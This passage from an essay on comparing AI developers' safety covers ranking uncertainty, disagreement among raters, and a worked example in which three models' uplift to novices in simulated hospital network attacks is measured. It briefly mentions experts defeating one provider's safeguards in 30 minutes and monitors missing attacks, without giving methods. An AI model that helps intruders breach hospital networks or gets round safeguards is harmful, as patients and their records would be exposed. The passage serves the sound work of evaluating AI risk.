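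No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and waiting for one would be dangerous and slow. Suppose an evaluator gives five developers the same good grade and watches them for ten years. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that none occurs is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the chance that none occurs is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be likely in both cases, even though the yearly risk is ten times higher in the second.

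Smaller incidents happen more often than catastrophes and could provide a partial check on an evaluator's judgement. If an evaluator predicts how many attacks a monitor will miss next quarter, it can later compare the prediction with the count. But this tests its judgement of monitors, not of catastrophes, and it works only at developers that disclose the count. An evaluator should label its grades for overall risk as opinions, because nobody has tested them against outcomes.

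### How uncertain ranks are

Schools and hospitals have countable outcomes, but they are still hard to rank. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) examined the A-level results of 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges in England. They adjusted for the students' earlier results, since a school with stronger students should do better anyway. In a random sample of 75 institutions, about two thirds of possible pairs were still too close to separate.

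A numbered list gives neighbours consecutive places whether they differ by a lot or by almost nothing. The evaluator can use a simulation to check how much to trust a rank. Each run draws a score for every developer from that developer's range of plausible scores and ranks the developers by those scores. If a developer places between second and sixth in 95% of thousands of runs, "second to sixth" is the result to publish.

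Checking whether 95% intervals overlap is too strict a test of whether two scores differ. If the scores have equal and independent standard errors of s, the standard error of the gap is 1.41 × s, so a gap of 2.77 × s is significant at the 5% level. The 95% intervals, however, overlap until the gap reaches 3.92 × s. Goldstein and Healy proposed narrower intervals for charts, which extend about 1.39 × s either way when the errors are equal. Two institutions differ significantly when these narrower intervals do not overlap.

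New York's published death rates for heart surgeons show how ranks can mislead. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reproduced the figures for 17 of the 87 surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients had been. The surgeon in last place had a rate of 5.45%, but the 95% interval of 2.9% to 9.3% included the state average of 2.99%. The surgeon one place higher had a rate of 5.14%, with an interval of 3.6% to 7.2%. The evidence that this surgeon was worse than average was stronger, because the estimate was based on 636 operations instead of 222.

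In one year, 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the full list to the other. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter considered this an inevitable result of ranking people whose performance was broadly similar, although critics took it as a sign of poor adjustment. Similar performance among developers could also allow one to rise from last place to the middle of a ranking without improving at all.

Publication can also change the data. After New York's programme began, the share of heart surgery patients whom hospitals reported as having congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991. Reporting more illness raises the expected number of deaths, which lowers a surgeon's adjusted death rate. Similarly, an AI developer that expects to be graded on serious incidents could start to classify more of them as minor.

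Goldstein and Spiegelhalter would use rankings to decide which institutions to examine more closely, not to judge them, and would print a warning beside any table that officials continue to publish. *Performance league tables*, an article on Britain's National Health Service, instead recommends control charts, which separate results that chance could explain from those that need another explanation, without ranking the institutions. The charts are most useful within a single system, according to the article. An evaluator could use one to follow a developer's monthly incident rate, but a chart comparing three developers would reveal little because one unusual company would pull the average towards its own rate.

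### Why raters disagree

Even a ranking with accurate uncertainty intervals reflects one evaluator's method, and another evaluator may reach a different order. The best evidence for this comes from ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

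They sorted all 709 indicators behind the ratings into 64 categories, estimated how each agency combined its category scores, and divided the disagreement among the agencies into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | Only one agency considers lobbying | 38% |
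| Weights | Both consider lobbying, but one counts it more heavily | 6% |

The same method works for AI evaluators. Suppose one evaluator gives Birch 80 for testing and 60 for monitoring, weights them equally and reports 70. Another gives it 70 for testing, 40 for monitoring and 30 for security, with weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, and reports 41. To explain the gap of 29 points, they can remove one difference at a time:

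measurement: 70 − (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40) = 15

weights: 55 − (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40) = 3

scope: 52 − 41 = 11

The 0.4 and 0.6 are the other evaluator's weights for testing and monitoring after leaving out security. Removing the differences in another order can change the split somewhat. Agreeing on weights would close only 3 of the 29 points. To resolve the 15 points that come from measurement, the evaluators would have to look at the same logs and find out why one rated monitoring higher than the other did. They can do this only if they publish their category scores as well as the totals.

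Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect". A company that did well in one of an agency's categories tended to do well in that agency's other categories, and this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An evaluator impressed by Alder's openness might likewise give its security too much credit. Having different people score each category, without seeing the other scores, should reduce this effect.

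Investors usually pay for ESG ratings, so fees from the rated companies cannot explain why the ratings disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects the disagreement to persist because ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. The risk of an AI catastrophe is a clearer concept, but evaluators have the same difficulty in practice because there are so few outcomes to measure.

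One response would be to make every evaluator use the same method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings because it would entrench an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage better research. Standardising what companies disclose has fewer drawbacks, since evaluators could still interpret the evidence differently. Agreement between evaluators also doesn't prove that their ratings are accurate. Credit agencies agree almost perfectly, yet bonds with the same A grade had very different default rates.

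### Three developers, from claim to publication

Suppose the evaluator extends its claim about Alder and Birch to Cedar. It wants to know whose most capable public model, on December 1, 2026, most increased a novice's chance of breaking into a hospital's network. The baseline, reasoning setting and safeguards stay the same. The evaluator can buy access to all three models, so Cedar's refusal to cooperate does not prevent the test.

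It recruits 1,600 novices in eight groups of 200. Four groups try to get into a copy of a hospital's network. The other four start inside it and try to reach the patient records. For each exercise, three groups each use one of the models and the fourth has only a search engine. In each search-engine group, 5% of the novices succeed.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access used for this claim | Public model | Public model | Public model |
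| Evaluator's experience with the company's models | 40 weekdays | 10 weekdays | 20 weekdays |
| Novices who got into the network | 25% | 17% | 31% |
| Novices who reached the records | 9% | 23% | 27% |
| Average increase over a search engine | 12 points | 15 points | 24 points |
| 95% range | 8–16 | 11–19 | 19–29 |

Cedar leads Alder by 12 points (95% interval 6 to 18) and Birch by 9 (3 to 15). Birch leads Alder by only 3 points (−2 to 8). The search-engine groups are the same for every model, so their random error cancels out of these gaps. In a simulation of the ranks, Cedar would almost always come first, but Alder and Birch would swap places in about 13% of draws.

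The evaluator then checks its own choices. It gave the two exercises equal weight, but someone else might reasonably give either one 70%. Its staff also wrote the novices' instructions, and because the staff know Alder's models best, the instructions may have suited Alder's model better than the others. Trials with other models suggest that better instructions could add up to 10 points for Birch and 5 for Cedar.

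| Assumption | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no bias | 12 | 15 | 24 | Cedar, Birch, Alder |
| 70% weight on getting in | 15.2 | 13.8 | 24.8 | Cedar, Alder, Birch |
| 70% weight on reaching the records | 8.8 | 16.2 | 23.2 | Cedar, Birch, Alder |
| Instructions cost Birch 10 points | 12 | 25 | 24 | Birch, Cedar, Alder |
| Instructions cost Birch 10 points and Cedar 5 | 12 | 25 | 29 | Cedar, Birch, Alder |

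Birch comes first, second or third depending on the assumptions. Cedar is ahead of Alder in every row. Without any correction for bias, the interval for the gap between them stays above 3 points at all three weightings, and correcting the suspected bias could only widen the gap.

Using bands would not solve the problem with the ranking. If the evaluator had set its limits at 10 and 20 points, Alder's range would cross the lower limit and Cedar's would cross the upper one. Birch's range would fit in the middle band only if the instructions had not lowered its score at all. A single limit at 18 points would separate Alder from Cedar, but the evaluator would be choosing it after seeing the results.

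The evidence therefore permits one pairwise statement:

> On December 1, 2026, Cedar's most capable public model increased a novice's chance of success in two simulated attacks on a hospital's network by about 24 percentage points, compared with 12 for Alder's.

The evaluator should add that it could not determine how Birch's model compares with the other two, and that the finding does not cover internal models or the companies' overall risk. It should also publish the table of assumptions so that, for example, a hospital worried mainly about intruders could apply its own weights.

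### Does refusing to rank protect the worst developer?

Publishing one comparison out of a possible three leaves Birch without a verdict. Critics can fairly object that evidence about AI will always be unequal, so an evaluator that waits for perfect conditions will never criticise anyone by name. Because the UK institute's report does not name Provider 1, that provider's customers cannot tell that experts defeated its safeguards in 30 minutes, and it faces less public pressure to improve them. Buyers still have to choose between developers without an evaluator's help, and they may rely on reputation or advertising.

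A false ranking, on the other hand, can penalize a developer for being open, for example by rating it the riskiest because it allowed longer tests. Its rivals then learn to share less, so the next ranking will rest on worse evidence.

Whether to publish a ranking depends on which comparisons are wrong as well as how many. Suppose an evaluator could publish 100 pairwise comparisons. In 60 of them it has similar evidence on both developers, and it gets 54 right. In the other 40 one developer was much more open, and the evaluator gets only 16 right because it tends to rate that developer too harshly. Overall it is right 70% of the time, which may seem accurate enough to publish. But a buyer who relied on it for the 40 unequal pairs would be right only 40% of the time, less often than by choosing at random.

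If the evaluator recorded its access, it can identify these 40 pairs, decline to compare them, and publish the other 60 comparisons, 90% of which are right. This answers much of the objection about protecting poor performers, provided the evaluator still publishes what it found at each company and lists what each one withheld. In the hospital case, Cedar refused every request and still received the only unfavourable comparison, because anyone could test its public model.

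Naming a company carries a risk that ranking its written policies does not. If the UK institute had named Provider 1 immediately, attackers would have learned which model to try. An evaluator in that position could give the company a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix the weakness, and then publish the company's name, the original result and whether the fix worked. Without a deadline, the company could easily remain anonymous permanently.

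### Signs of an unsupported comparison

| Sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The ranking has no ranges | Neighbouring companies may be too close to separate |
| The order depends on weights that nobody varied or published | A different but reasonable choice might reverse it |
| The same grade covers different harms, with no definition | Equal letters may stand for very different risks |
| "No problem found" at one company ranks above a measured problem at another | The first company may simply have had less testing |
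| The most open company comes last, and the report does not list what others withheld | Openness may have produced the difference |
| A company changed places and the report calls this progress | Ranks move by chance when companies are close |
| Several rankings agree, but they use the same documents | They may share the same errors |
| The evaluator does not disclose who pays it | Its income may depend on a company in the table |

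None of these signs proves that a comparison is wrong. Cedar might be riskier than Alder even if the evaluator left out the ranges. But a reader who notices one of these signs can ask the evaluator for the missing information, and should not rely on the ranking until it arrives.
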